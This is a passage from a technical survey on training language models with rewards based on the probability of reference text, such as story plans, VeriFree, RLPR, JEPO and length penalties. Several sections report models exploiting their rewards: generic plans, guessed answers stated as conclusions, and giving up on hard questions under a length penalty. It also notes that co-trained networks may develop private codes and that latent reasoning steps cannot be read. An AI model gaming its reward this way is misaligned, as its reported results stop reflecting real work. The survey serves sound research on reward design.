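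The model first reasons about this material and then writes a detailed plan. The generator receives the story information and the plan, but not the reasoning. The reasoning therefore affects the reward only through the plan, and a false or irrelevant step does not lower the reward if the plan is still useful.

Gurung and Lapata trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The generator was a copy of the same model from before training.

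### How people judged the chapters

To test the assumption behind the reward, Gurung and Lapata had the generator write new chapters and asked people who work in creative writing to compare them in pairs. They used five chapters from each of the four test books, which gave 20 judgements for each comparison between two methods. The table compares chapters written using the trained 7-billion-parameter model's plans against chapters written without a plan and chapters written using the untrained model's plans. The percentages leave out ties. The counts of wins, losses and ties are calculated from the two sets of percentages in the paper.

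| Quality | Against no plan | Wins–losses–ties | Against untrained plans | Wins–losses–ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 76.5% | 13–4–3 | 64.7% | 11–6–3 |
| Plot | 52.9% | 9–8–3 | 62.5% | 10–6–4 |
| Characters | 46.7% | 7–8–5 | 61.5% | 8–5–7 |
| Development | 52.9% | 9–8–3 | 66.7% | 10–5–5 |
| Creativity | 81.2% | 13–3–4 | 70.6% | 12–5–3 |
| Language | 80.0% | 12–3–5 | 58.8% | 10–7–3 |

Trained plans' overall advantage over the generator alone is barely large enough to be unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.05 in a simple sign test). Their advantage over untrained plans, which measures the effect of training, could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.33). Trained plans brought little or no gain over the generator in plot and characters, which is surprising for a method that trains a model to plan. Untrained plans did better on both, winning 72.2% of plot comparisons and 68.8% of character comparisons against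 the generator, yet they lost to trained plans when the two were compared directly. Such contradictions are to be expected with so few judgements.

The results for the 3-billion-parameter model were weaker. People preferred its trained plans to no plan in 52.9% of cases, and they preferred the untrained plans for creativity and language. Its trained plans still raised the perplexity of the real chapter slightly in three of the four genres, while the larger model's trained plans lowered it in all four, from 0.60% for historical fiction to 1.68% for science fiction.

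Gurung and Lapata also compared improvement in perplexity, the measure underlying the reward, with human preferences for chapters. Over 60 comparisons, the rank correlation was 0.33 (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect match), which is modest support for the assumption. Inconsistent human judgements may partly explain the low correlation. When three people judged the same 20 pairs, their agreement on overall quality was only 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

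Fine-tuning the generator directly on the real chapters worked much worse. The generator overfitted the small dataset and produced repetitive text, and people preferred the chapters from trained plans in 90% of cases. In early trials, people almost always preferred the author's real chapter to anything the models wrote, so resemblance to the author's writing is a sensible target for models this weak. It may become a worse target as models improve.

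### What a frozen reader prevents

Two networks that learn to communicate together can develop a private code. In *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (2019), pairs of networks trained together developed idiolects, to the point that a network could not fully interpret its own messages. A planner and a generator trained together could do the same. Freezing the generator prevents this because the generator can't learn new meanings, so the planner has to use language that already works on an ordinary language model.

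The planner can still adapt to the generator's quirks. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) trained four types of speaker to describe things to a fixed listener, which had to identify what they meant. The fixed listener succeeded in 80% to 93% of cases and human listeners in 68% to 87%. People could still mostly understand the speakers, but all four did better with the listener they had trained on, by 1 to 12 percentage points.

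Giving the text to unrelated models is a stronger test. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (2024) reports such a test for mathematical reasoning written by a Llama model. As the reasoning became more useful to Llama during training, it also became more useful to three models from other families, including GPT-2, which is probably too small to decipher a sophisticated hidden code. Gurung and Lapata's human judges read only the chapters, so their judgements don't show whether the plans would help another reader.

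### What the reward leaves open

Perplexity gives every token of the chapter equal weight, and most tokens have little to do with the plot. In a chapter of 2,500 tokens, a 2% improvement in perplexity means saving about 73 bits. A plan could do this by correctly predicting a few surprising events, but also by saving 0.03 bits on every token, such as by setting the right tone or tense. Reaching the 0.05% threshold requires saving less than 2 bits, so guessing the name of one new character could be enough to raise the reward from 0 to 0.5. This may be one reason people saw gains in language and creativity but hardly any in plot, though the samples are too small to tell.

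The trained model also copied more from the story information. The share of three-word sequences in the larger model's traces that did not appear in that information fell from 60.7% before training to 29.8% after. A good plan should use the facts of the story, but restating them is different from working out what follows from them.

The reward can favor the worse of two plans, as one pair of traces in the paper shows. Both concern a chapter in which girls at a home for unwed mothers cast a spell on their doctor. The untrained model's trace begins with repeated empty placeholders but then describes the events in order, with the characters' doubts and motives. It improved perplexity by 1.50%, for a reward of 0.9. The trained model's trace mentions the spell, then apparently jumps to the end of the novel, where a character is reunited with her daughter, and finishes by repeating that the chapter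 ends with a sense of closure. It improved perplexity by 2.58%, for the full reward.

One author's choice may not be the right standard for judging a plan. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) says that the reward measures support for the observed continuation without assuming that it is the only valid story. The reward never marks another story as wrong, but GRPO ranks the plans for a chapter against each other and gives higher rewards to those that better predict the author's version. If the author has a character forgive her brother, a plan in which she leaves him will usually score lower, even if it would make a better chapter. The synopsis limits this problem by fixing the main events in advance, but it also leaves less for the model to plan.

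### Generic plans and a contrastive reward

Gurung and Lapata noticed some repetition in the trained model's reasoning traces and suggested using more data or keeping the model closer to its starting point. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025) returned to the task in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* and found that the reward had led the model to write generic remarks, such as that the chapter is interesting, instead of specific plans. This is probably because a specific guess sharply lowers the reward when it is wrong, whereas a vague remark is safe.

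Their solution was to subtract half of the improvement that the same plan brings to a random chapter from another book:

$$R = I(\text{real chapter}) - 0.5 \times I(\text{random chapter})$$

A vague plan that improves both chapters by 2% now scores 1, while a plan that improves only the right chapter by 2% scores 2. The ratio of different words to total words rose from 0.046 in the old plans to 0.136 in the new ones. For a chapter in which police question a woman named Louise, the old reward produced a plan that twice called the chapter important and twice said the reader would be eager to know what happens next. The new reward produced a plan in which an officer tells Louise she is accused and she answers with sarcasm.

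The new formula still gives generic advice half its former value. It also rewards a plan when it makes the other book's chapter harder to predict, which a planner might achieve just by filling the plan with names from its own book.

### Other uses of a known good text

Wang, Que and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, used perplexity to search for plans instead of training a model to produce them by trial and error. A language model drafts a plan for an existing story, then revises it one segment at a time, keeping whichever version gives the story the lowest perplexity. The model has access to the story while it revises, unlike the planner in Gurung and Lapata's method, which never has access to the real chapter. Copying from the story would be the easiest way to lower the perplexity, so the instructions have to discourage it. The search made the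 plans longer and more predictive. Wang's team removed plans that repeated themselves or never reached a conclusion, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the remaining 20,000.

*OPERA* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model partly for reconsidering its work. A step counts as reconsidering if it contains a phrase such as "wait" or "but" and raises the log-probability of a reference text, however slightly. A second part of the reward ranks each attempt against the others for the same prompt by how probable it makes the reference text. The model itself supplies these probabilities, so the method lacks the protection of a separate frozen reader. A Llama model's average benchmark score rose from 18.47 to 40.97 after it was trained on example traces and then with this reward. But language models graded the writing, and Jiang and colleagues consider such judges biased and poorly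 calibrated.

### Shorter plans through latent reasoning

Gurung and colleagues mainly aimed to reduce the computation needed to reason about stories. In their method, LiteReason, the model can write a tag that switches it to latent reasoning for a few steps before it goes back to writing. During those steps, a small added network turns the model's internal state into its next input without producing any words. The final plan is still in ordinary language, so the frozen generator can use it as before, but a person cannot read the latent steps.

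The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model. The score is the contrastive reward, and the token counts include the latent steps.

| Model | Score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.067 | 832 |
| Trained with written reasoning | 0.666 | 721 |
| Trained with LiteReason | 0.478 | 193 |
| LiteReason, added network not updated during training | 0.560 | 622 |
| LiteReason prompt, no added network | 0.449 | 983 |

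LiteReason kept 69% of the gain from ordinary training with about a quarter of the tokens. It also halved the tokens the model wrote during training, from 109 million to 55 million. When the models handled one chapter at a time, the average time fell from 6.46 to 1.84 seconds. The LiteReason model took 2.21 seconds even when the prompt did not ask for latent steps, so most of that saving came from shorter written reasoning.

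People compared the resulting chapters, making 20 judgements for each pair of methods. Ordinary training ranked first and LiteReason second, both clearly ahead of the untrained model and two other latent methods.

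## Reasoning rewarded by the probability of a reference answer

Even when the answer to a question is known, a simple program often cannot check whether a response matches it. If the training data gives an answer as 8/5, a program that compares strings will reject "1.6", and a correct answer in law or medicine can take many more forms. Developers can have a second language model judge whether two answers agree, but that model takes up memory during training, and the model being trained may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

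The methods in this section need no judge. After the policy writes a reasoning trace, the training program puts the reference answer where the policy's own answer would have gone and records the probability the policy gives it. The higher this probability, the higher the reward for the trace. The story-plan reward is similar, but it used a frozen model to read the plan, while here the policy usually reads its own trace.

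### A smoother outcome reward

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, call their version VeriFree. For a question *q*, a trace *z* and a reference answer *a\**, the reward is

$$R(z) = p(a^* \mid q, z)$$

Suppose the model writes the reference answer 20% of the time after a certain trace. An outcome reward gives this trace 1 on one attempt in five and 0 on the others, an average of 0.2. VeriFree gives it 0.2 every time. If only one string counts as correct, the two rewards have the same expected value, but VeriFree's does not depend on which answer the model happens to sample. Zhou and colleagues prove that VeriFree's updates are never more variable than those of the outcome reward.

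VeriFree therefore tests the steps no more than an outcome reward does, so the trace that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the 6s still earns nearly the full reward.

The two rewards differ when an answer has several correct forms, because VeriFree counts only the reference answer. Zhou's team limited this problem by training on about 61,000 questions with reference answers of fewer than seven tokens. In a separate test on mathematics, accuracy improved slightly when they supplied several equivalent forms of each answer.

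On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, VeriFree raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model from 59.8% to 67.2%, while training with a verifier model raised it to 65.9%. The difference was smaller at 4 billion parameters (63.5% with VeriFree and 63.0% with the verifier) and at 1.7 billion (46.9% and 47.0%), as one would expect, since the two rewards have nearly the same average.

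### Averages, logarithms and pooled traces

VeriFree's reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the reference answer. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) object in *RLPR* that a single unlikely token then dominates the reward. If three tokens have probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 makes the product five times as large. RLPR instead uses the mean of the token probabilities, which rises only from 0.54 to 0.55 in this example.

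The mean can also stay high when the most important word has a low probability. If the reference answer is "the defendant is not liable" and a trace wrongly argues for liability, the model may give "not" a probability of 0.01 and the other four words 0.95 each. The mean is still 0.76, compared with 0.95 after a trace that argues correctly.

RLPR then subtracts the score that the answer gets without any trace, and sets negative results to zero. The subtraction cancels out of the advantages, as the no-thought baseline did in RLP, but setting negative results to zero gives the same reward to all traces that do worse than no trace, so training no longer favors the least harmful of them.

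With Qwen2.5-7B, RLPR averaged 53.6% over seven benchmarks, compared with 52.0% for a method that uses a verifier model, 52.6% for outcome rewards checked by rules and 49.4% for VeriFree. Yu and colleagues ran VeriFree themselves because its published results covered only Qwen3. Part of RLPR's lead over rules probably comes from the rules marking some answers wrongly, since the training questions exclude mathematics and rules are poor at marking free-form answers.

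Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, start from the log-probability of the reference answer, because they want to train on long answers such as proofs. Their own method, JEPO, pools the *G* traces for a question before it takes the logarithm:

$$R(z_1,\dots,z_G) = \log\left(\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} p(a^* \mid q, z_i)\right)$$

The advantage of one trace is this value minus the same value calculated from the other traces. It measures how much the value would fall without that trace.

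The table shows the three rewards for four traces that give the reference answer the same probabilities as the four thoughts in the RLP example. Each advantage compares a trace with the other three, and the logarithms are base 2.

| Trace | Probability of the answer | Advantage, probability | Advantage, log-probability | Advantage, JEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | +0.28 | +2 | +0.68 |
| B | 0.10 | −0.12 | −0.67 | −0.21 |
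| C | 0.05 | −0.18 | −2 | −0.32 |
| D | 0.20 | +0.02 | +0.67 | +0.03 |

Training with the log-probability reward moves the model away from the worst trace as strongly as it moves it toward the best one. Finding one good trace matters more than avoiding a bad one under the other two rewards.

*NOVER*, in full *NOVER* (2025), ranks traces by the perplexity of the reference answer, which a separate proxy model calculates. It also adjusts for the length of the trace. For an answer of *L* tokens and a trace of *T* tokens, the adjusted perplexity is

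$$P = \exp\left(-\frac{\log p(a^* \mid q, z)}{L \times \max(1,\, 1 + \log T)}\right)$$

and lower is better. The adjustment helps long traces considerably. A trace of 1,000 tokens after which the answer's tokens have a typical probability of 0.37 scores as well as a trace of 10 tokens after which they have a probability of 0.66. The paper describes the factor as a correction for a length bias in perplexity, but it could also reward padding.

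### Training the answer along with the trace

Training with these rewards can also directly make the reference answer more probable after each trace. VeriFree weights this update by the answer's current probability given the trace. The exact gradient of the log-probability reward gives every trace a weight of 1.

Zhou and colleagues hypothesize, but did not test, that the constant weight of 1 makes a model's answer depend less on its reasoning. Suppose a trace concludes that 7 apples remain, but the reference answer is 6. Training with a weight of 1 teaches the model to write 6 after an argument for 7, whereas VeriFree's weight would be close to zero. The danger depends on the setting, because Tang and colleagues found that weights between 0 and 0.01 worked best for short mathematical answers and a weight of about 1 worked best for longer ones.

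RLPR has no such term, so the model can improve its score only by writing traces that already make it likely to give the reference answer.

### Why long answers need a logarithm

Suppose a better trace raises the probability of a short answer from 0.2 to 0.5. The probability reward rises by 0.3 and the natural-log probability by 0.92, and either increase gives training a clear signal.

If a better trace raises the probability of every token in a 300-token answer from 0.70 to 0.72, the total probability rises from about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁴³. The probability reward is effectively zero in both cases, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the smaller value to exactly zero. The log-probability rises by about 8. RLPR's mean rises by 0.02, which is small but usable.

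Using the logarithm of the probability as the reward also gives more weight to questions that the model usually gets wrong even after improving. Raising an answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.002 adds as much reward as raising it from 0.4 to 0.8.

### Meta's comparison on mathematics

In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) compared these rewards under the same conditions. The team, mostly from Meta, trained the 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, both already tuned to follow instructions. Two of their datasets, MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000), have short answers that a program can check.

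For each question, the policy generated 32 traces. The last column of the table shows ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to give the reference answer without a trace. "Greedy" is the percentage of right answers when the model always chooses the most probable token, and "sampled" is the percentage when it draws tokens at random from its probabilities. For the reinforcement learning methods, the figures are averages of two training runs.

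| Model, dataset and measure | Untrained | Outcome reward | Log-prob. | Average log-prob. | Probability (VeriFree) | Average probability (as in RLPR) | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH, greedy | 17.13 | 42.74 | 43.30 | 43.66 | 44.19 | 43.95 | 14.43 |
| sampled | 10.77 | 41.36 | 34.66 | 34.83 | 41.39 | 38.38 | 10.00 |
| perplexity | 67.29 | 13.87 | 2.21 | 2.25 | 7.14 | 2.95 | 2.63 |
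| Qwen, MATH, greedy | 21.19 | 55.85 | 56.84 | 56.11 | 56.46 | 57.41 | 18.32 |
| sampled | 16.63 | 55.36 | 44.18 | 42.45 | 53.32 | 47.34 | 12.00 |
| perplexity | 8.92 | 8.25 | 1.55 | 1.64 | 5.85 | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR, greedy | 10.05 | 28.55 | 32.40 | 32.20 | 31.75 | 30.75 | 9.88 |
| sampled | 5.20 | 28.54 | 17.97 | 18.32 | 28.47 | 21.71 | 5.14 |
| perplexity | 137.25 | 16.89 | 2.30 | 2.32 | 10.28 | 3.71 | 2.74 |
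| Qwen, DeepScaleR, greedy | 14.02 | 38.30 | 37.92 | 38.12 | 38.68 | 39.20 | 11.52 |
| sampled | 11.00 | 38.56 | 25.79 | 25.82 | 36.83 | 28.79 | 6.48 |
| perplexity | 13.12 | 34.85 | 1.80 | 2.02 | 15.28 | 2.33 | 2.14 |

With greedy decoding, the rewards lead to similar scores. Kwiatkowski and colleagues write that all the probability-based rewards beat the outcome reward, but on DeepScaleR, Qwen scored slightly lower with the two log-probability rewards than with the outcome reward. Only Llama on DeepScaleR shows a lead of more than two points.

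Models trained with the log-probability reward lose 9 to 14 points of accuracy when they draw their tokens at random, while those trained with the outcome reward lose almost none. The log-probability models have better perplexity, however, and with Qwen on DeepScaleR the outcome reward even made perplexity worse than before training. Raising the probability of the right answer from 0 to 0.01 barely changes the outcome reward or the plain probability, but it changes the log-probability enormously. The log-probability models therefore keep some probability on every plausible answer, which lowers their accuracy when they sample but means they are seldom confidently wrong.

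The log-probability models also have lower perplexity than the fine-tuned models in all four cases, so writing a trace helped them predict short mathematical answers better than they could by learning from the answers alone.

The team tested JEPO only with groups of four traces. At that size, it performed about as well as the plain log-probability with greedy answers. With sampled answers it did better every time, by 3.5 to 6.2 points, though its perplexity was worse. This fits the worked example, in which JEPO penalized a bad trace less. Tang and colleagues found JEPO clearly better than the plain log-probability on MATH, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues suspect that sampling explains the disagreement.

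### How the trace disappears

The other two datasets have long answers that a program cannot check. Alpaca contains general instructions with model responses, and NuminaProof contains mathematical proofs. Each dataset provided about 50,000 training examples, and the policy wrote four traces per example. The table gives the perplexity of the reference answer, followed by the average trace length in tokens. The length includes formatting, which accounts for the 5 tokens recorded for fine-tuning without a trace.

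| Reward | Llama, NuminaProof | Qwen, NuminaProof | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.62; 474 | 3.27; 226 | 3.85; 134 | 4.04; 84 |
| Log-probability | 3.04; 9 | 2.77; 5 | 2.56; 14 | 2.44; 17 |
| Average log-probability | 3.06; 9 | 2.78; 9 | 2.57; 14 | 2.44; 14 |
| JEPO | 3.04; 34 | 2.78; 14 | 2.57; 15 | 2.45; 17 |
| Average probability | 3.05; 9 | 2.78; 10 | 2.59; 9 | 2.46; 15 |
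| Probability | 3.62; 470 | 3.27; 225 | 4.84; 59 | 3.66; 17 |
| Fine-tuning, no trace | 3.04; 5 | 2.77; 5 | 2.56; 5 | 2.44; 5 |

The log-probability reward matched fine-tuning almost exactly because it eliminated the reasoning. On proofs, Llama's traces shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting, so the training became ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers with a few words in front.

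On mathematics with short answers, the traces also became shorter at first under the log-probability reward, but then recovered. Qwen's traces ended at 381 tokens on MATH and 533 on DeepScaleR, about twice their original length. Under outcome rewards and plain probability rewards, the traces did not shorten at first.

The table in Kwiatkowski and colleagues' paper suggests that the collapse is not limited to log-probability rewards, although they treat it as a property of those rewards. Average probability also caused it. Plain probability preserved the traces on proofs, but only because the models learned nothing from it. On Alpaca, where it did change the models, the traces shrank too.

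The researchers offer an explanation for the initial shortening, with some evidence. The untrained models predict a reference answer better when it directly follows the question than when a trace comes between them. To measure the effect of length, the researchers generated 1,000 traces for each of 100 questions. Among traces for the same proof question, longer ones tended to give the answer a lower log-probability. This pattern was hidden when all the questions were pooled, but it drives the update because training compares only traces for the same question. With plain probability on MATH, the within-question correlation between length and probability was slightly positive, which fits the lack of initial shortening there.

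It is less clear why the traces never recover on long answers. One hypothesis is that long traces take longer to learn because it is harder to tell which of their many tokens helped, but the researchers point out that this does not explain why plain probability avoids the dip on mathematics. Another hypothesis is that a long answer gives the model time to reason inside its own layers as it writes, which makes a written trace less necessary. The researchers suggest testing this with answers of intermediate lengths.

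A simpler reason may be that a published proof contains its own reasoning, and the model predicts each token given all the earlier ones. After the first few lines of the proof, a trace may therefore do little to improve the predictions. A short answer such as 33 contains no reasoning to help the model predict it.

Several remedies failed. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model and a penalty for each token below a minimum length, set between 100 and 500 tokens, both kept the traces longer but made the reference answers less probable. The researchers then trained a model to give reference answers after its own untrained traces, so that it would be used to a trace before the answer. When they started from this model, the traces settled at around 100 to 200 tokens, but the perplexity stayed close to that of fine-tuning.

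More training might help. Tang and colleagues report that JEPO eventually predicted proofs better than fine-tuning did. According to the Meta team, Tang's group trained for about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. Tang and colleagues also warn that JEPO works poorly on proofs if the log-probability is divided by the length of the answer. The average log-probability in Meta's comparison did not have this problem, perhaps because without pooling the division only changes how much each question counts.

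All these results on long answers measure how well a model predicts the reference answer. They don't show whether the model's own proofs were correct or its own responses useful, with or without a reasoning trace.

In the story experiments, the planner still wrote hundreds of tokens after training on a perplexity reward. This may be because the model that read its plans was frozen and so could not learn to do without them. No one has tested this explanation directly.

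### Guesses stated as conclusions

A trace can raise the probability of the reference answer by stating it. If the model writes "the answer is B" and B is right, the reward is as high as if it had carefully derived B. The model doesn't see the reference answer while it writes, but it can guess it.

A model may have no idea which of four options answers a question. If it writes nothing useful, each option has a probability of 0.25. If it names one at random, that option might get 0.97 and the others 0.01 each.

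| Trace | Average probability reward | Average log-probability reward |
|---|---|---|
| Names no option | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| Names an option at random | 0.25 | −3.46 |

Plain probability gives the two the same expected reward. The log-probability reward strongly discourages the guess, because three times out of four the guess makes the right answer very unlikely. This is an advantage, but the same penalty applies equally to honest reasoning that often goes wrong. Early in training, a short, noncommittal trace may be safer than a long attempt that ends in a wrong conclusion, which could be another cause of the initial shortening.

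Neither reward distinguishes a correct answer that was guessed from one that was derived. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), which examines shortcuts in models' answers to difficult science questions, conjectures that training on final answers makes these shortcuts rational, because guessing an answer and checking whether it fits always earns more reward than giving up. The paper suggests a controlled training experiment to test this. If the conjecture holds for outcome rewards, it should also hold for VeriFree, since the expected reward is the same.

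A separate reader would not solve the problem, because any competent reader can repeat an answer stated in the trace. One would have to alter or remove parts of the trace. A later section describes tests that do this to check whether a model uses its reasoning.

*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) describes a countermeasure for a related task, in which one model rewrites a question to make it easier for a second model to solve. The easiest way to do this is to put the answer into the question. To discourage that, the training program uses a third model to measure the perplexity of the reference answer before and after the rewriting, and deducts a penalty if the perplexity falls by more than a set proportion.

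The same penalty would not work for reasoning traces. Unlike a rewritten question, a good trace is supposed to make the answer easy to predict, so the penalty would apply to sound derivations as well as leaked answers.

### Credit for tokens and segments

Two recent methods try to use the reference answer to reward parts of a trace. Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, begin with the log-probability reward and then adjust the advantage of each token. They calculate how probable the token is when the prompt includes the reference answer, and compare this with its probability under the original model without the answer. Tokens that become more probable when the answer is known get more of the credit. The advantage of token *t* is

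$$A_t = A + \lambda\,|A|\,w_t$$

where *A* is the advantage of the whole trace, $w_t$ is the token's adjusted score between −1 and 1, and λ is less than 1. The adjustment can strengthen or weaken the update for a token but never reverse it. Piao and Park report that training can become unstable without such limits.

On seven mathematics and science tests, GeneralThinker averaged 33.97%, compared with 31.49% for the plain log-probability reward and 31.48% for an outcome reward. More than half of the lead comes from AMC23, where the score rose from 20% to 30%, a difference of about four questions. On four tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the three methods averaged 37.04%, 36.37% and 34.56%, respectively.

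This weighting could make the problem of stated guesses worse. The token that becomes most probable when a model has the answer is often the answer itself. If "6" appears in the first line of a trace and is correct, it may get more credit than the steps that justify it. Piao and Park cap extreme scores, which limits the effect but does not remove it.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues, in *P2S*, argue that rewarding only the answer's probability lets models reach it through flawed logic. Their method divides the trace into segments of equal length and scores the text up to the end of each segment by how well it predicts the remainder of a model trace. From this they subtract the score obtained with that text masked, so that a continuation which is easy to predict anyway earns nothing. The program tries every possible starting point in the model trace and keeps the best result:

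$$r_i = \max_t \left[\log p(s_t \mid q, z_{\le i}) - \log p(s_t \mid q, \text{masked } z_{\le i})\right]$$

Here $z_{\le i}$ is the trace up to segment *i*, and $s_t$ is the model trace from point *t* onward. The last segment instead gets the log-probability of the reference answer. Later segments get more weight, to allow for exploration and corrections at the start, but the published weights differ only slightly (0.73 for the first segment, 0.88 for the second and close to 1 from the fourth). The program uses these scores only when no attempt at a question is correct, so an outcome reward provides no signal.

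The model trace is the method's weak point. The policy writes several candidate traces with the reference answer in its prompt, and the program keeps the well-formatted one that makes the answer most probable. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that such candidates can be trivial or logically flawed, but their filter checks only format and probability. A candidate that just stated the answer, copied from the prompt, would pass the filter, and the segment rewards would then train the policy to imitate it.

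## Rewards for shorter reasoning

Most of the rewards described so far ignore trace length, yet models that learned to reason at length often write far more than a question needs. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows a 1.5-billion-parameter model repeatedly rechecking its answer to 1 + 1. Long traces take more time and computing power and give a reader more to check.

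### The cost of a trace in bits

The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is a way to choose between explanations of some data. It charges for the bits needed to state the explanation and for the bits still needed to state the data once the explanation is known:

$$L = L(\text{explanation}) + L(\text{data} \mid \text{explanation})$$

The best explanation minimizes the total number of bits needed to state both the explanation and whatever it leaves unexplained in the data. A straight line through 1,000 measurements might take 50 bits to state and save 2 bits on each measurement. A curve through every point would fit the measurements exactly, but its coefficients could take as many bits as the measurements themselves.

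For a question *q*, we can treat the reasoning trace *z* as the explanation and the reference answer *a\** as the data. With the code lengths from the first section, the total is

$$L = -\log_2 p(z \mid q) - \log_2 p(a^* \mid q, z)$$

Suppose that without a trace, the model gives the right answer a probability of one in a thousand, so encoding the answer takes about 10 bits. A trace of 400 tokens at 1.5 bits per token takes 600 bits, so even if it makes the answer certain, the total rises from 10 bits to 600. At this rate, a trace would have to be shorter than seven tokens to reduce the total, so rewarding the model only for minimizing the total would train it not to reason.

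The reason is that the principle counts information, and a trace for a mathematics problem contains almost none that is not already in the question. Given enough time, anyone can work out from the number 8,633 alone that its prime factors are 89 and 97. But a language model does only a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it may give the right factors a low probability if it has to answer at once. A trace spreads the computation over many tokens. The written steps add to the description length, which does not take into account the computation they make possible.

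The principle suits explanations that apply to many cases. If a 600-bit description of a method saved 10 bits on each of 100 answers, it would save 400 bits overall.

### Charging for time

The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that also counts computation. Under this measure, the cost of a text *x* is

$$Kt(x) = \min_{p} \left(|p| + \log_2 t(p)\right)$$

where *p* is any program that outputs *x*, |*p*| is its length in bits and *t*(*p*) is the number of steps it takes. Doubling the running time costs one bit.

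We can apply this roughly to the example by counting each token as one step and taking the language model as given. Answering at once takes 10 bits for the answer and almost none for time. Reasoning for 400 tokens takes 8.6 bits for time and none for the answer, if the trace makes it certain. The trace itself adds no bits, because running the model produces it. Reasoning now takes 1.3 fewer bits than answering at once, and the two are equal at 1,000 tokens. That limit is sensible because someone who could check guesses would need about 1,000 of them to find a one-in-a-thousand answer.

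Rewarding a system for better compression is also an older idea. Since the early 1990s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has argued that a curious learning system should receive a reward whenever it gets better at compressing what it has already observed. If *C* is the number of bits the system needs for its history *h*, the reward for a learning step is

$$r = C_{\text{before}}(h) - C_{\text{after}}(h)$$

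Schmidhuber calls this compression progress. Random noise gives no reward because learning can't help compress it, and familiar text gives none because the system already compresses it well. RLP's reward has the same form, with a thought in place of a learning step. However, the improvement lasts only while the thought is in the context. Compression progress does not penalize long computation, but one version of Schmidhuber's formula adds the logarithm of the running time to *C*, as Levin's measure does.

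The length rewards that developers use today are simpler. Most add a penalty for length or a bonus for brevity to an outcome reward, and so set how many extra tokens a correct answer is worth.

### A penalty for every token

The simplest version subtracts a fixed amount for each token. For a trace of *L* tokens, the reward is

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \lambda L$$

where the first term is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Latent Thinking*, trained Llama-3.2-1B with this reward and a λ of 0.005. The table shows their results on GSM8K. The last column is calculated from the published averages.

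| Training step | Accuracy | Tokens | Accuracy minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.9% | 78.4 | 0.147 |
| 30 | 41.6% | 48.2 | 0.175 |
| 50 | 35.6% | 29.4 | 0.209 |

The model lost a third of its correct answers while its reward went up. With a penalty of 0.005 per token, cutting two tokens raises the reward as much as gaining one percentage point of accuracy. The model cut 49 tokens, equivalent to 24.5 points of accuracy, and lost only 18.3 points, so training optimized the reward as it was defined.

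One problem is that a penalty rate suited to one model can be far too high for another. The penalty subtracted 0.39 from the average trace's reward, when a right answer was worth 1. The same rate would subtract 50 for a trace of 10,000 tokens.

The formula also penalizes wrong answers for their length, so the model can get a higher reward by giving up on hard questions. On GSM-Hard, which puts larger numbers into the same kind of problem, the model's average reward before training was −0.33, while an empty answer would have scored 0.

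If the penalty applied only to right answers, the same rate would no longer favor the model with shorter reasoning. Assuming right answers are of average length, the original model would score 0.33 and the model at step 50 would score 0.30. At twice the rate, the model at step 50 would again score higher, at 0.25 to the original's 0.12. Restricting the penalty to right answers therefore helps only if the rate is also moderate.

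The model also began writing less on easier questions. On MultiArith, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, its accuracy fell from 97.8% to 83.9%. The reward there also fell slightly, from 0.77 to 0.75, so the model had shortened its reasoning more than even this penalty justified.

Xie and colleagues used this run as a baseline for their own method and reported only one penalty rate. The run shows that a length penalty can fail badly, but a lower rate might have worked better.

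### A bonus below a target length

Developers can also set a length limit during training and count any answer that exceeds it as wrong. Liu and colleagues tested such limits on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's reasoning. A limit of 8,192 tokens shortened the model's reasoning traces by 71% and reduced accuracy by only 1.6 points. But this method also counts a correct derivation as an error if it exceeds the limit.

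Their own reward, LASER, keeps the credit for long right answers and adds a bonus for short ones:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1.5 & \text{right, at most } L_T \text{ tokens} \\ 1 & \text{right, longer than } L_T \\ -0.5 & \text{wrong} \end{cases}$$

where $L_T$ is the target length. An answer in an invalid format gets −1. The model may write up to 16,384 tokens during training, so it rarely runs out of room. The table gives averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

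| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | 10,177 |
| Limit of 8,192 tokens | 55.3% | 2,915 |
| Limit of 4,096 tokens | 49.4% | 1,646 |
| Bonus for being shorter than the group | 55.1% | 3,402 |
| LASER, target 4,096 | 58.7% | 3,636 |
| LASER, target 8,192 | 60.2% | 4,509 |
| LASER-D, targets from 4,096 | 60.3% | 3,520 |

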